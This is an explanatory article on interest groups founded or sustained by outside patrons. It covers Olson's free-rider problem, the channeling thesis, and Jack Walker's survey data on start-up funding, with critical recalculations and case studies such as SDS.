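# Interest Groups and Movements Founded by Their Funders

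## Why groups need outside money, and what funders are said to do with it

An interest group is a voluntary association, independent of the government, that tries to influence what the government does. Examples include trade associations, professional societies, environmental organizations and civil rights organizations. Many are funded by their members' dues. Others rely on a patron, a person or institution outside the membership that pays for the group to start or to continue. Sometimes the patron had the idea for the group before it had any members. Social scientists have studied patrons closely since the 1970s, mostly in the United States, and have argued about why a group would need one and how the money affects the group's goals and methods.

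The definition of an interest group is very wide, as the sociologists Andrews and Edwards (2004) point out in *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*, and most of the argument concerns one kind, the citizen group. The political scientist Jack Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, sorted groups by who may join. Most national associations, such as the American Dental Association and the National Soybean Producers Association, require members to belong to some occupation or industry. Citizen groups, such as Common Cause, Young Americans for Freedom and Friends of the Earth, are open to anyone. The category is imprecise (Walker included the Veterans of Foreign Wars because, by his account, it did not insist that members be veterans), but it picks out the groups that people form around a cause instead of a livelihood.

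### Foundations, charities and advocacy organizations

The best-known institutional patron is the private foundation, which holds an endowment, usually from one family or company, and gives part of it away each year as grants. A Brookings chapter on American foundations (2016) contrasts foundations with hospitals and museums, which must spend their money on their own operations. In almost every US state, a foundation's board may move funds from one activity to another whenever it likes. The chapter also cites the Foundation Center's estimate that foundations gave more than $42 billion in 2007. Under federal tax law, a grant-making foundation must distribute about 5 percent of the value of its assets each year or pay a 30 percent tax on the shortfall, as the sociologist Edward T. Walker explains in *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization* (2015). Foundations therefore always need recipients,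 though most give only a modest share of their grants to social movements.

Most recipients take one of two legal forms, named after paragraphs of the US tax code. A 501(c)(3) organization is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and foundations can give to it without much trouble. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and it may lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, is what people in politics usually mean by an advocacy organization. It may lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work. Its donors get no charitable deduction, and a foundation that funds one must ensure and document that the money goes to charitable purposes. Many causes have a pair of organizations, one of each kind.

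These rules lean on a group before any funder has expressed a view about tactics. Activists noticed this early. INCITE!'s *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded* (2007), a book by a network of radical feminists of color, links the spread of the 501(c)(3) form among social justice groups since the late 1970s to their wish for foundation grants. Very few charities lobby: Andrews and Edwards cite a count in which between 1.2 and 1.5 percent of 501(c)(3) organizations reported any lobbying expenses in the years from 1989 to 1998, although advocacy in a looser sense is common among them. Funders are unsure of the boundary as well. ICNC's *Dollars and Dissent* (2022), a report from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, lists among the common tensions for foundations whether the law lets them support movements that lobby at all. (It does, within limits. A private foundation may not earmark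 a grant for lobbying, but it can give general support to a charity that does some.)

### Why people do not pay for groups they agree with

The older account of how groups form doesn't require patrons. David Truman, a political scientist, argued in 1951 that groups arise more or less spontaneously when an economic or political disturbance upsets people's lives. The people affected begin to talk to one another, realize they share an interest, and form an association if they feel strongly enough. The new association disturbs other people, who organize in turn, and waves of group formation follow until things settle down. Plenty of historical cases fit this account. When Congress passed new laws on pollution and workplace safety around 1970, business organized to defend itself, and Jack Walker remarked that Truman would have predicted it.

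In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. Groups try to get collective goods, which he defined as goods that cannot feasibly be withheld from anyone in the group if anyone in the group has them. A tariff, for example, raises the price for every producer in the industry, including those who gave nothing to the lobby that won it, so each producer has little reason to give.

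Suppose that 10,000 people live around a polluted lake and that a cleanup would be worth $50 to each of them, or $500,000 in total. A campaign for the cleanup costs $200,000, or $20 per resident. Suppose also that the campaign's chance of success is proportional to the money it raises, reaching certainty at $200,000. One resident's $20 then raises the chance of success by one part in 10,000, which is worth half a cent to her ($50 divided by 10,000).

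She is $19.995 better off keeping her money, whatever the other 9,999 do. If they all pay, she ends up with just under $50 by staying out and $30 by joining in. If none of them pays, she ends up with nothing by staying out and loses $19.995 by joining in. Her $20 would have to raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points to be worth paying on selfish grounds. Everyone else around the lake faces the same choice, known as the free-rider problem, so nobody pays and the lake stays dirty, even though each of them would have gained $30 if all had paid.

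Olson insisted that his argument holds even when everyone in a large group agrees about the goal and how to reach it. To the objection that a sensible person will pay because otherwise others will stop paying too, he replied that in a large organization the loss of one dues payer is too small for anyone else to notice, so it drives nobody away. His favorite illustration was the state. Patriotism is about as strong a motive as politics has to offer, yet no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions. Olson expected some voluntary action in small groups, where each member's share matters more, though usually too little. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources, notes that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

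Olson's argument may apply less well to causes, because it assumes self-interest. In the lake example, the resident's $20 produces $50 of expected benefit, nearly all of it for her neighbors, so she should pay if she values a neighbor's dollar at more than about 40 cents. Olson largely recognized this, but he thought such altruism too rare to matter much where economic interests are at stake. He conceded in a footnote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic groups. Later studies of members support that concession. Andrews and Edwards report that people join for a much wider mix of reasons than material gain.

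But altruism does not solve every version of the problem. Suppose the campaign achieves nothing until it has the full $200,000, because with less it cannot hire a lawyer and a hydrologist. Then the first $20 helps nobody, and even a generous neighbor has no reason to send it unless she expects thousands of others to do the same. A single rich donor who cares about the lake can write a check for the full amount. This is probably the better argument for why causes end up needing patrons, because it does not depend on people being selfish.

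### Two remedies and an entrepreneur

Olson allowed large groups two ways to overcome free riding. One is to offer a selective benefit, which members get and non-members do not. The textbook case is the pair of linked associations for retired teachers and retired persons that became today's AARP. Their combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, and according to Jack Walker, medical insurance, group tours and discounts drew people far more than any policy on old age did. The other way is coercion, as when unions use closed shops and automatic payroll deductions or governments collect taxes. Many professional associations used a milder form, making membership a condition of certification until a 1978 Supreme Court decision ended the practice.

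In 1969 Robert Salisbury, another political scientist, shifted attention from the people who join a group to the person who starts it, whom he called an entrepreneur, almost in the business sense. The entrepreneur invests capital (savings, unpaid time, a borrowed office) in producing benefits and offers them to possible members in return for dues. The benefits may be material, like insurance, or they may be the pleasure of company, which Salisbury called solidary, or the satisfaction of having one's views expressed in public. The group lasts as long as members find the benefits worth the dues and the entrepreneur gets enough back, often a salary, to carry on. A political entrepreneur in this sense starts a group on their own initiative and looks for members or money afterwards.

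Salisbury explained why an individual would have a personal reason to organize a group, which neither Truman nor Olson had quite done. He left open where the starting capital comes from, and researchers took a long time to look closely at the entrepreneurs who start groups. According to *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996), research on how groups form still dealt with members and patrons and included little about what founders did or why.

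Citizen groups have a harder time supporting themselves in these ways. Only about 15 percent of the citizen groups that Jack Walker surveyed offered insurance, and on average they drew about 1 percent of their revenue from insurance commissions and services to individuals. They also cannot withhold licenses or deduct dues from paychecks. Citizen groups are harder to start, too. A trade association grows out of a few dozen firms whose managers already know one another. It can run for years on a tiny budget without professional staff, and the managers charge their travel to their firms. The possible members of a citizen group number in the millions, are mostly strangers, and may not yet have a clear idea that they want an organization. To reach enough of them, the group needs a fairly large staff at the outset, before it has any dues to pay them with. This is the same problem as in the example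 of the lake campaign, which achieves nothing with less than $200,000, but on a national scale.

### The channeling thesis

Funders who back a movement are usually said to channel it toward moderate goals, professional organization and conventional tactics. The standard statement of this view is a 1986 study of the Black civil rights movement by the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert. Others had argued that outside money and professional staff accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s, but Jenkins and Eckert compared newspaper reports of protest with funding records and found that the protest came first. According to the sociologist Pamela Oliver's summary in her lecture slides *Organizational Issues* (2014), foundations and other elite donors gave mostly to moderate organizations, favored them more as the protests went on past the mid-1960s, and cut back after 1973, when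 the disruption had died down.

The study's conclusions are milder than the thesis that grew out of it. Some of the money went to organizations with a known militant record, apparently to support rather than moderate them, and it did not seem to distract the movement from the Black Power agenda.

The meaning of "conventional tactics" depends on how one separates inside tactics from outside ones. Inside tactics work through officials and experts, such as advice, lobbying and negotiation. Outside tactics work through the public, such as protest and mass campaigns. Disciplines draw the line in different places. Political scientists often count any appeal to the public as an outsider tactic, even a drive to get people to mail postcards to Congress, while scholars of social movements, as Andrews and Edwards note, usually reserve the term for threats, disruption and illegal acts. The sociologist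 Debra Minkoff (1995) draws a line closer to the second, between protest, which goes outside established institutions, and advocacy, which uses their routine channels. The broader usage suits the study of funders better. A foundation may refuse to fund a sit-in but willingly pay for television advertisements, and the narrower usage would group those advertisements with lobbying even though they are aimed at the public.

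Channeling can happen in two ways. In selection, the funder chooses which groups to fund but doesn't change them. Suppose two civil rights groups are the same size, one sues and the other marches, and a foundation funds only the one that sues. In five years the litigators have forty staff and the marchers have four, so the movement as a whole looks more like the litigators, though the foundation has changed nobody's opinions. The evidence for selection is good. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) matched grants made between 1961 and 2000 with an inventory of the environmental groups active in that period. The money favored groups that avoided protest and kept to mainstream ideas, as well as older groups and groups in the Northeast. Some of this may be due to paperwork rather than politics. Grant-makers often demand reports and accounts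 that only a professional organization can produce, as Edward T. Walker observes, and professional organizations tend to be more moderate.

Pressure means the funder gets a group it supports to change what it does. This is harder to document because it takes a record of what the group wanted beforehand. *The Price of Civil Rights*, by the political scientist Megan Ming Francis, provides such a record for the early National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The group was campaigning against lynching and mob violence in the early twentieth century, and Francis argues that funders used their financial leverage to redirect it toward education, a process she calls movement capture. A funder can also write limits into the grant. In the Niskanen Center's *How Philanthropy Diverts Social Movements*, the researcher Erica Kohl-Arenas discusses the California farm worker movement,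 whose foundation backers would not support strikes, boycotts or picket lines.

How much such a limit constrains a group depends on what other money the group can raise. When the Ford Foundation rescinded a grant offer to INCITE!, members quickly made up the loss with house parties, phone calls and T-shirt sales. A group without members to raise money would have had to accept the funder's terms or close.

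### Citizen groups after 1960

Selection and pressure both require a movement that existed before the funder arrived. In the civil rights case, protesters had already formed one, so the money wasn't needed to explain why people had organized. Tim Bartley, a sociologist who studied forest certification, has described a third mechanism, in which foundations build the field themselves.

The existence of so many citizen groups needs explaining. Half of the citizen groups that Jack Walker found in a 1980 survey had started since 1960, and over those twenty years they multiplied at twice the rate of occupational groups. Walker treated this figure with caution, because a survey reaches only the groups that still exist. If citizen groups tend not to last long, a survey in any year will seem to show a recent boom. But other counts also suggest growth. About 16 interest groups were concerned with federal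 policy toward American Indians in 1960, and at least 48 were in 1980. Historians of the women's, environmental and old-age movements describe similar surges.

Walker listed developments that helped groups form, including a better-educated public, computerized direct mail, cheap long-distance calls and the example of the civil rights demonstrations. These make it easier to find the 10,000 people around the lake, but they do not make a $20 contribution more worthwhile to any of them. Groups appeared despite Olson's objection, as Truman had expected, but Truman could not explain how they overcame it. Walker described the result as "a swarm of organizational bumblebees", flying about while political scientists could not explain how they stayed up.

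## What Jack Walker's survey measured and found

Walker argued that the new citizen groups survived because their leaders had found donors outside the membership. Testing this required data on many groups, which nobody had in 1980. Theorists drew on a few well-known cases, and most histories followed a single group or a small cluster. Walker therefore used a mail survey to collect a few facts about each of a large number of groups.

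### The questionnaire and the groups that answered it

No reliable list of national interest groups existed, so Walker compared several directories and chose Congressional Quarterly's *Washington Information Directory* as the most balanced. From it he took the voluntary associations that were open to members and had some concern with national policy. During 1980 and 1981 he delivered questionnaires to 913 of them and got 564 usable replies. The paper prints a response rate of 64.8 percent, but 564 out of 913 is 61.8 percent. The printed rate would be correct for about 870 questionnaires, so Walker may have excluded some forty groups without mentioning it, or the figure may be an error. Either rate is respectable for a mail survey.

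Patrons also funded Walker's study. In his acknowledgments, he thanks the Earhart Foundation for the grant that "originated" the research, and the National Science Foundation and others for the grants that "maintained" it.

Walker excluded trade unions and business corporations because people do not join them entirely by choice and because they stay in existence by other means. He also excluded organizations without an open membership, such as public interest law firms, university research centers, consulting firms, advisory committees and the lobbying offices of states and cities. His definition did not cover groups devoted to worship, recreation or charity, or groups that worked only in one state or region.

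The omission of law firms and research centers matters most for the argument about patrons. An organization with no members collects no dues, so it has to rely on grants, gifts or fees. If Walker had included such organizations, he would probably have found even more patronage among groups that work for a cause. The survey also left out unions, but Walker mentions them as donors to the National Council of Senior Citizens and the Leadership Conference for Civil Rights.

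Walker first separated citizen groups from groups that require an occupation for membership, which made up almost four-fifths of the sample. He then divided the occupational groups by where their members worked, to see whether interest groups split between business and government, as the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought American politics did. He put the Mortgage Bankers Association in the profit sector because its members work for private firms, and the International Association of Fire Chiefs in the nonprofit sector because its members work for public agencies. In 67 groups, such as the Society of American Foresters, the two kinds of member were so evenly balanced that Walker created a mixed category. "Nonprofit" here describes the members' employers. Walker counted Common Cause, which is legally a nonprofit organization, as a citizen group.

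| Type of group | Where members work | Groups | Share of sample | Received start-up aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sector | Private firms, or for fees | 179 | 31.7% | 33.9% |
| Mixed | Private and public sectors about equally | 67 | 11.9% | 56.1% |
| Nonprofit sector | Government and nonprofit institutions | 201 | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| Citizen groups | No requirement | 117 | 20.7% | 89.0% |

(Walker prints 36.6 percent for the nonprofit sector's share, but 201 out of 564 is 35.6 percent. The figures for start-up aid leave out 19 groups.)

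### Who paid at the start

The last column shows Walker's main finding, the share of groups that reported receiving any financial help from an outside source when they began. It was 89 percent for citizen groups, 34 percent for profit-sector groups, and about 57 percent across all four types. The gap between citizen and profit-sector groups fits Walker's claim that citizen groups need more at the outset.

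A yes could mean a friend's small check or the group's whole first budget. The question did not cover the amount or who had the idea for the group, so the answers don't show whether the donor founded it.

The figure also covers only groups that still existed in 1980. Suppose 200 citizen groups start, 100 with outside money and 100 without. By 1980, 80 of the funded groups and 10 of the others survive. A survey that year finds that 80 of the 90 survivors, or 89 percent, had start-up aid, although only half of the original groups did. Something like this probably happened. Walker thought that citizen groups died more often than occupational ones, and he observed that most civil rights and peace movement groups that failed to find adequate patronage had disappeared by the early 1980s. So the 89 percent is better evidence that citizen groups seldom last without early outside money than that they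 cannot start without it.

Walker then asked who the donors were. He split the sample at the end of the Second World War, partly because this divided it almost in half and partly because private foundations and activist government agencies multiplied after the war. The citizen groups answered as follows.

| Source of start-up aid | Citizen groups begun by 1945 (35) | Citizen groups begun 1946–1980 (79) |
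|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 65.7% | 68.4% |
| Foundations | 17.1% | 39.2% |
| Other associations | 5.7% | 22.8% |
| Government | 8.6% | 10.1% |

A group could name more than one source, and the newer groups did so more often. The percentages naming each source add up to 140 for the newer groups and 97 for the older ones. Foundations account for much of the difference. They had helped to start 6 of the 35 older groups and 31 of the 79 newer ones. Those are small numbers, but chance would rarely produce a jump of that size. Other associations also became much more active, setting up new groups to build networks around civil rights, the elderly or the handicapped. The share naming gifts from individuals rose by less than three points among citizen groups and fell from 26 to 21 percent among nonprofit-sector groups, so Walker's figures do not support his statement that such gifts had been rising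 steadily in all four sectors.

Government money went mainly to groups of professionals and administrators. Among nonprofit-sector groups, the share with government start-up aid rose from 11 percent to 31 percent. Walker writes that the government "supplanted" foundations there, but foundations had helped 33 percent of the same groups, so "caught up with" would be fairer. He explains that when Congress created a program that sent money to states and cities, the federal officials in charge needed regular contact with the people who would run it locally, so they urged those people to form an association. The association could share information, settle on standard procedures, draft model bills and build support for the program in Congress.

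Patrons also differed in when they began giving money. For each kind of patron, Walker looked at all the groups it had ever funded and checked whether the money came at the group's start or only later.

| Patron | Groups supported | At the start, as the only patron | At the start, with other patrons | Only after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 257 | 41.7% | 22.1% | 36.2% |
| Foundations | 189 | 15.7% | 34.4% | 49.9% |
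| Government | 210 | 12.8% | 17.2% | 70.0% |

Walker took this as a measure of how bold patrons were, because it takes boldness to fund an untested entrepreneur or a controversial cause. He judged wealthy individuals to be by far the most adventurous patrons. Government agencies usually waited until a group had a track record.

The percentages imply that, of the 564 groups in the sample, about 107 started with individuals as their only patrons, about 30 with only foundations, and about 27 with only government agencies. The small number for foundations suggests that they did not routinely create interest groups by themselves. In about 65 other groups, a foundation was one of several patrons at the start, but the survey replies don't show whether it led the others or followed them.

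### Who was still paying in 1980

Walker also asked each group about its current budget. These figures are averages across groups, so a tiny association counts as much as one with millions of members.

| Share of 1980 revenue from | Dues | Publications and conferences | Individuals | Foundations | Government | Other associations | Investments, sales, loans and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
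| Profit sector | 76.8% | 12.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Mixed | 47.7% | 26.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| Nonprofit sector | 45.7% | 17.6% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| Citizen groups | 36.3% | 11.1% | 17.2% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 4.0% | 9.7% |

The average citizen group drew 43 percent of its revenue from patrons and 47 percent from its members, counting dues, publications and conferences. The average profit-sector group drew 3 percent from patrons and 89 percent from members.

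Walker warned that this contrast exaggerates the independence of business groups. Many people who pay dues to a trade or professional association charge them to their employer, so the employer is an unlisted patron. Large firms also pay far more than small ones. In the 1940s about 5 percent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied about half of its funds. In 1981 the US Chamber of Commerce had 215,000 members, most of them small firms, who paid about $265 each on average, but dues ranged from $100 to more than $75,000 for a handful of corporations, and the big payers dominated its board. Walker could not get reliable figures on how common such arrangements were, but he thought they closely resembled the subsidies that foundations and agencies give to other groups. A trade association's patrons are among its members, though, while most of a citizen group's patrons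 are outside it.

Groups that began with money from one kind of patron tended to receive money from that kind of patron later. Walker measured this tendency with a correlation called tau-b, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The correlation between receiving a patron's money at the start and receiving it in later years was .44 for individuals, .43 for foundations, .37 for government agencies and .21 for other associations. If half of all groups had begun with gifts from individuals and half received such gifts now, a correlation of .44 would mean that 72 percent of the groups that began with gifts still get them, while 28 percent of the other groups now get them. For .21 the figures would be about 60 and 40 percent.

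Walker inferred that groups keep some financial connection with their sponsors throughout their existence, and that they break free more easily from a parent association than from a foundation or a rich donor. This goes a little beyond his data, which record only kinds of patron, so a group that was started by one foundation and is now funded by another would count as a match. A match could also occur without a lasting tie. A group that studies the problems of old age, for example, will interest foundations in its first year and its twentieth, whether or not the early grant created any obligation.

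### Government money and a taste for government

Walker tested whether groups agreed with their patrons, but only when the patron was the government. He asked each group whether it wanted the government to provide more, fewer or the same social services and whether it wanted more, less or the same regulation of business, and combined the answers into one scale. Many groups refused to answer, saying they had no general view, which left 319. Of the groups with government money, 46 percent wanted more government and 23 percent wanted less. Of the groups without it, 21 percent wanted more and 62 percent wanted less. The correlation was .32.

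Part of this correlation could arise because trade associations tend to dislike regulation and rarely get grants. Walker therefore repeated the calculation within each type of group. The correlation was .33 in the profit sector, .28 in the mixed category and .21 among both nonprofit-sector and citizen groups. Only 55 citizen groups had answered, though, and a correlation of .21 in so small a sample could fairly easily arise by chance.

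Walker concluded that agencies are unlikely to sponsor groups that do not share their basic political sympathies. The same figures could appear even if the agencies had no preference. A group that pays its staff out of federal grants has a reason to favor larger federal programs, and may have come to that view only after its first grant. Groups that distrust the government may never apply. An association for the disabled may want more public services because its members need them, and qualify for grants because it helps deliver those services, without its opinions affecting its funding or the reverse. Distinguishing among these explanations would require knowing what each group wanted before it got the money. Walker, who called his evidence circumstantial, asked only once, about current opinions.

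Citizen groups received 30 percent of their revenue from individuals and foundations together, and 9 percent from government. Walker had no comparable test of whether groups agreed with the individuals and foundations that funded them. He thought patrons were unlikely to support groups whose general approach to social policy they did not share, which is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish it.

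### Groups formed from the top down

Walker concluded from his survey figures and the groups' founding dates that most groups of the 1960s and 1970s had not forced their way into politics from outside, but had been created by patrons "in a form of political mobilization from the top down".

Walker's main evidence was that the groups often formed after the laws were passed. His sample included 46 groups representing the elderly, and more than half of them began after 1965, when Congress passed the Older Americans Act and created Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. He saw the same order in education, mass transportation and environmental protection. Walker thought that the pressure came as much from inside the government, where officials and their allies wanted organized support for programs they had already begun, as from outside it. In the textbook account, citizens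 organize first and then press a passive legislature for a law.

Several of the largest foundations had begun serious work only in the 1950s and were looking for a role. According to Walker, foundation officials believed that representative government would remain stable only if the anger in the protests and riots of the period could be expressed through legitimate organizations. The channeling thesis attributes a similar motive to foundations, although Walker thought that patrons, on the whole, widened representation.

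The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. Medicare disturbed many lives, so Truman's theory also predicts new groups after 1965, with or without grants. The groups for the elderly also don't stand out much, since half of all the citizen groups in the sample had started since 1960.

Government agencies gave start-up aid to 31 percent of the nonprofit-sector groups that began after 1945 but to only 10 percent of the citizen groups. The idea that a new law creates an agency, which then pays for an association, therefore explains well why fire chiefs and transit managers have associations, but it explains much less about citizen groups such as Friends of the Earth. If patrons formed citizen groups from the top down, those patrons were mostly individuals and foundations, and the dates of federal laws are only indirect evidence about them.

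Walker allowed that popular discontent produces some groups and that individual entrepreneurs, working largely on their own, produce others. But he held that patrons largely determine how many groups exist and of what kinds. He predicted that if all patronage suddenly vanished, the only groups left would be a few unstable insurgent groups that lasted as long as people stayed angry, and some solid associations of small, close-knit communities such as a trade or a profession.

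Election law comes close to an experiment in limiting what patrons can give. Thomas Gais's *Campaign Contribution Limits* examines political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. With few exceptions, federal law barred individuals from giving any one committee more than $5,000 a year, too little for a patron to cover the cost of finding thousands of small donors. Groups that lobbied faced no such limit. Gais, who had worked with Walker on the survey, found that business dominated the committees even more than it dominated interest groups elsewhere, while citizen groups were well represented in lobbying. Committees without a company, union or other institution behind them often spent most of what they raised on more fundraising, and they were more likely to be in debt and less likely to survive. This is roughly what Walker would have predicted, though some of the gap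 must be due to tax law, which bars charities from election work.

### Two student organizations

Walker illustrated his argument with two student organizations whose patrons failed them in different ways.

Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) began in 1959 as an offshoot of the League for Industrial Democracy, a small socialist organization that had relied mainly on private gifts for decades. In the early 1960s the League threatened to withdraw its support over supposed Communist infiltration, but SDS still grew. In 1962, 150 activists met in Port Huron, Michigan, to ratify its manifesto, and by 1966 it had more than 20,000 dues-paying members. It also had over 300 full-time field workers organizing in poor neighborhoods of large industrial cities. SDS collected dues and gifts, but its main source of income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers, which paid for the neighborhood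 campaign and much of the group's publishing and research.

In the late 1960s SDS turned from a broad student movement into something like a revolutionary vanguard, though some of its leaders warned against this. The union eventually ended its grants, and according to Walker the staff and the central organization collapsed almost immediately. What remained split into quarreling factions and finally gave rise to the Weathermen, a terrorist group that came to finance itself mainly by robbing banks.

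Walker takes the case to show that a challenging group can go only as far as its patrons will tolerate. But the infighting began before the grants stopped, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse was due to the money. The grants also did not keep SDS moderate while they lasted. The union could decide whether SDS had a staff, but the members set the group's direction, and the union apparently could not control what SDS believed. In the terms of the channeling debate, the union's pressure failed, and selection followed when the grants stopped.

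The National Student Association kept its patron, but it nearly collapsed after students learned in 1967 that the Central Intelligence Agency had been funding it for years. Walker blames the agency's unpopularity with the students the association hoped to recruit. The secrecy probably did damage too. A citizen group needs money, but it also needs people to trust that it speaks for its members, and a donor who provides the money can destroy that trust.

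Walker also writes that the effort to organize college students failed largely because no patron would back it. This fits poorly with his own account of SDS, which had a patron for years and then lost its support.

### The 1985 survey and the 1991 book

Walker repeated the survey in 1985. According to his archived data set, *Activities and Maintenance Strategies of Interest Groups in the United States* (1991), the two surveys went to every voluntary membership organization in the 1979 and 1984 editions of the Washington directory, with additions from the *Encyclopedia of Associations*. The questionnaires again covered how groups paid for their start and what they offered members, and also covered the kinds of lobbying they did.

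Walker died in a car crash before finishing his book based on both surveys, and a team of collaborators, including his former student Mark Peterson, completed the manuscript, as UCLA Luskin's *Peterson on Advancing Scholarship Amid Personal Loss* recounts. *Mobilizing Interest Groups in America* came out in 1991. The book keeps the argument about patrons, in a chapter on origins and maintenance that Walker wrote with David King, and adds an account of what groups do with the money.

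Gais and Walker give that account in a chapter on the choice between inside and outside tactics. The chapter grew out of an April 1983 conference paper on the first survey. Gais, Peterson and Walker cite that paper in *Interest Groups, Iron Triangles and Representative Institutions in American National Government* (1984). The book's general claim is that a group considers its own survival when it chooses a political strategy. According to the summary in *Resources and Agendas* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2021), the book found that groups that rely more on patronage are much more likely to use outside strategies.

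The finding looks like the opposite of the channeling thesis, which holds that funders steer groups toward conventional methods. Much of the conflict comes from the word "outside". Gais and Walker used it in the broad sense common among political scientists, which includes press campaigns as well as marches. Weiler and Brändli (2015) use it the same way in *Inside vs. Outside Lobbying*. In this sense, a group whose foundation pays for advertisements but not for sit-ins becomes more of an outside group even as it becomes less disruptive.

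Groups that need donors also have a reason to want publicity. Suppose an association of pharmacists objects to a new labeling rule. Its staff can call the agency, get the rule changed and tell the members, who see the difference in their shops. An environmental group might win a rule change just as quietly, but its donors would see nothing and might give to someone else next year. Weiler and Brändli, citing Gais and Walker, explain that groups working for a cause use outside tactics partly to be noticed and to attract resources from new supporters.

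But patronage may not explain the difference. Groups that rely heavily on patrons are mostly citizen groups, while those that rely on dues are mostly trade associations. Citizen groups might turn to the newspapers because officials do not consult them, whoever funds them. Weiler and Brändli found some support for this by comparing Germany with Switzerland, where frequent referendums give officials a reason to consult groups that could defeat a law at the polls. Swiss cause groups used a more even mix of inside and outside tactics than German ones, but industry groups and unions showed no such difference. The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that access to officials can change a group's tactics even when its funding stays the same.

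Gais later described what patrons get in terms that favor the channeling thesis. A patron, in his account, pays a large share of a group's costs, usually in exchange for special status or some control over its goals or tactics. These privileges lose their value when many people share them, so a group can never have many patrons. His example is a public-interest organization that wanted to prove that campaign donors influence legislators. A wealthy supporter had asked for the study and offered to pay for it, and the staff thought it fit their mission. The supporter had chosen their next project without changing anyone's views.

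A direct test of channeling with Walker's data would compare citizen groups with one another, separate protest from publicity, and separate foundations from individual donors. Few researchers have returned to the question. Google Scholar listed more than 1,400 citations of Walker's book by January 2021, but Marchetti (2021), in *The Modern Legacy of Mobilizing Interest Groups in America*, found that most scholars cite it only in passing or for its methods. She considers the findings on patrons and on inside and outside lobbying especially worth re-examining now that groups can mobilize people online. When Walker mailed his questionnaires, groups had to pay for postage, telephone lines or advertising to reach the public. Patronage may have been correlated with outside tactics in the 1980s partly because citizen groups without a patron could not afford them.

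## What it means for a funder to found a group

Suppose a retired teacher decides to fight a planned highway. She writes the leaflets, calls a public meeting and gets $5,000 from a rich friend for postage and a part-time assistant. In another city, a foundation decides that the country needs a new organization on transport policy. Its staff draw up a plan, hire a director and promise to cover the budget for three years. Both groups would have counted equally toward Walker's 89 percent of citizen groups with start-up aid, even though the foundation created its group and the friend only helped the teacher start hers.

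Walker's claim that most groups of the 1960s and 1970s arose "at the bidding of the patrons" requires that patrons commonly initiated groups, as the foundation did. His figures fit the claim, but they would fit equally well if most founders, like the teacher, had the idea themselves and then got money from rich friends.

### Degrees of founding

In the widest sense, a group is patron-founded if its idea, its first leader or its first budget came mainly from a funder. The three often come from different people, so a group can be patron-founded to different degrees. The table lists the possible arrangements in order of how much the funder does.

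| Arrangement | What the funder does | What others do |
|---|---|---|
| Later maintenance funding | Pays for a group that already exists | Everything up to that point |
| Seed money for an independent founder | Pays some or all of the first budget | Have the idea, lead the group, look for the money |
| Open call for founders | Describes a group it would like to see and invites applications | Write the plan and offer to lead |
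| Funder-conceived group | Has the idea, recruits the leader and pays | Run the group |
| Front group | Sets the group up or takes it over, controls it and hides the fact | Lend it a public face |

Later maintenance funding isn't founding, but the table includes it because people often confuse it with the other entries. Seed money is a borderline case. If one donor supplied the whole first budget, the group is patron-founded in the wide sense, even though the founder thought of it and leads it. Open calls, which some AI safety funders use, are also ambiguous, because an applicant may have wanted to start such a group for years or may have thought of it on reading the announcement.

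A group is a front only if its sponsor controls it and hides that control. A foundation that creates a group and puts its own name on the first press release has not set up a front, even if it tightly controls the group's money. A company that secretly funds a group it cannot control has not set up a front either, though the secrecy may be wrong for other reasons.

How to classify a real case depends on who had the idea, who chose the first leader, whether a constituency already existed, who can close the group, and whether the sponsorship is public.

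Who had the idea is probably the most important of these and the hardest to settle. Plans for organizations tend to come out of several conversations, and each side may later remember suggesting it. It helps to ask what would have happened if the funder had said no. The teacher would probably have written her leaflets anyway and mailed fewer of them, whereas the transport organization would not exist. The choice of first leader is easier to trace, since hiring leaves records.

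A constituency here means people who already see themselves as sharing a cause and have some way of acting on it. If a foundation pays for a national office to serve a dozen neighborhood committees that are already fighting highways, it has founded the office but not the campaign.

A funder can close a group in two ways. If it appoints the board, it can have the board dissolve the group. If it only supplies 90 percent of the budget, it can withdraw, and the group will probably close unless another donor steps in. The funder's power to close the group therefore depends partly on how many other donors there are, and it can change over time. A group that began as one foundation's project may have fifty donors ten years later.

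Disclosure varies independently of the rest. Students ran the National Student Association, and the Central Intelligence Agency was paying for it in secret.

### Asking the founders

If Walker's question could not distinguish between the teacher and the foundation, an obvious remedy is to ask founders how their groups began. The political scientists Anthony Nownes and Grant Neeley did this in the 1990s by surveying 60 founders of national public interest groups, a category that largely overlaps with Walker's citizen groups. They tested three explanations of how groups form, which credit patrons, disturbances and entrepreneurs respectively.

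*Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* concludes that scholars should reject "any strong version" of Walker's argument. Its survey found that many public interest groups form at the behest of patrons, but most form because aggressive, independent entrepreneurs start them. The survey gave fairly good support to a modified version of Truman's theory. Many founders had acted in response to a specific event or series of events that they could easily identify. A disturbance may not bring in members, as Truman thought it would, but it can prompt one person to start a group.

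They also concluded that the free-rider problem doesn't arise for most new groups. This is mostly a point about scale, not a refutation of Olson. The campaign to clean up the polluted lake needs $200,000, but somebody who is angry enough can start an organization with a few friends and a few thousand dollars. The founder doesn't need 10,000 strangers to pay, so their free riding doesn't stop her. It becomes a problem later, when she needs more money, for example to hire a hydrologist.

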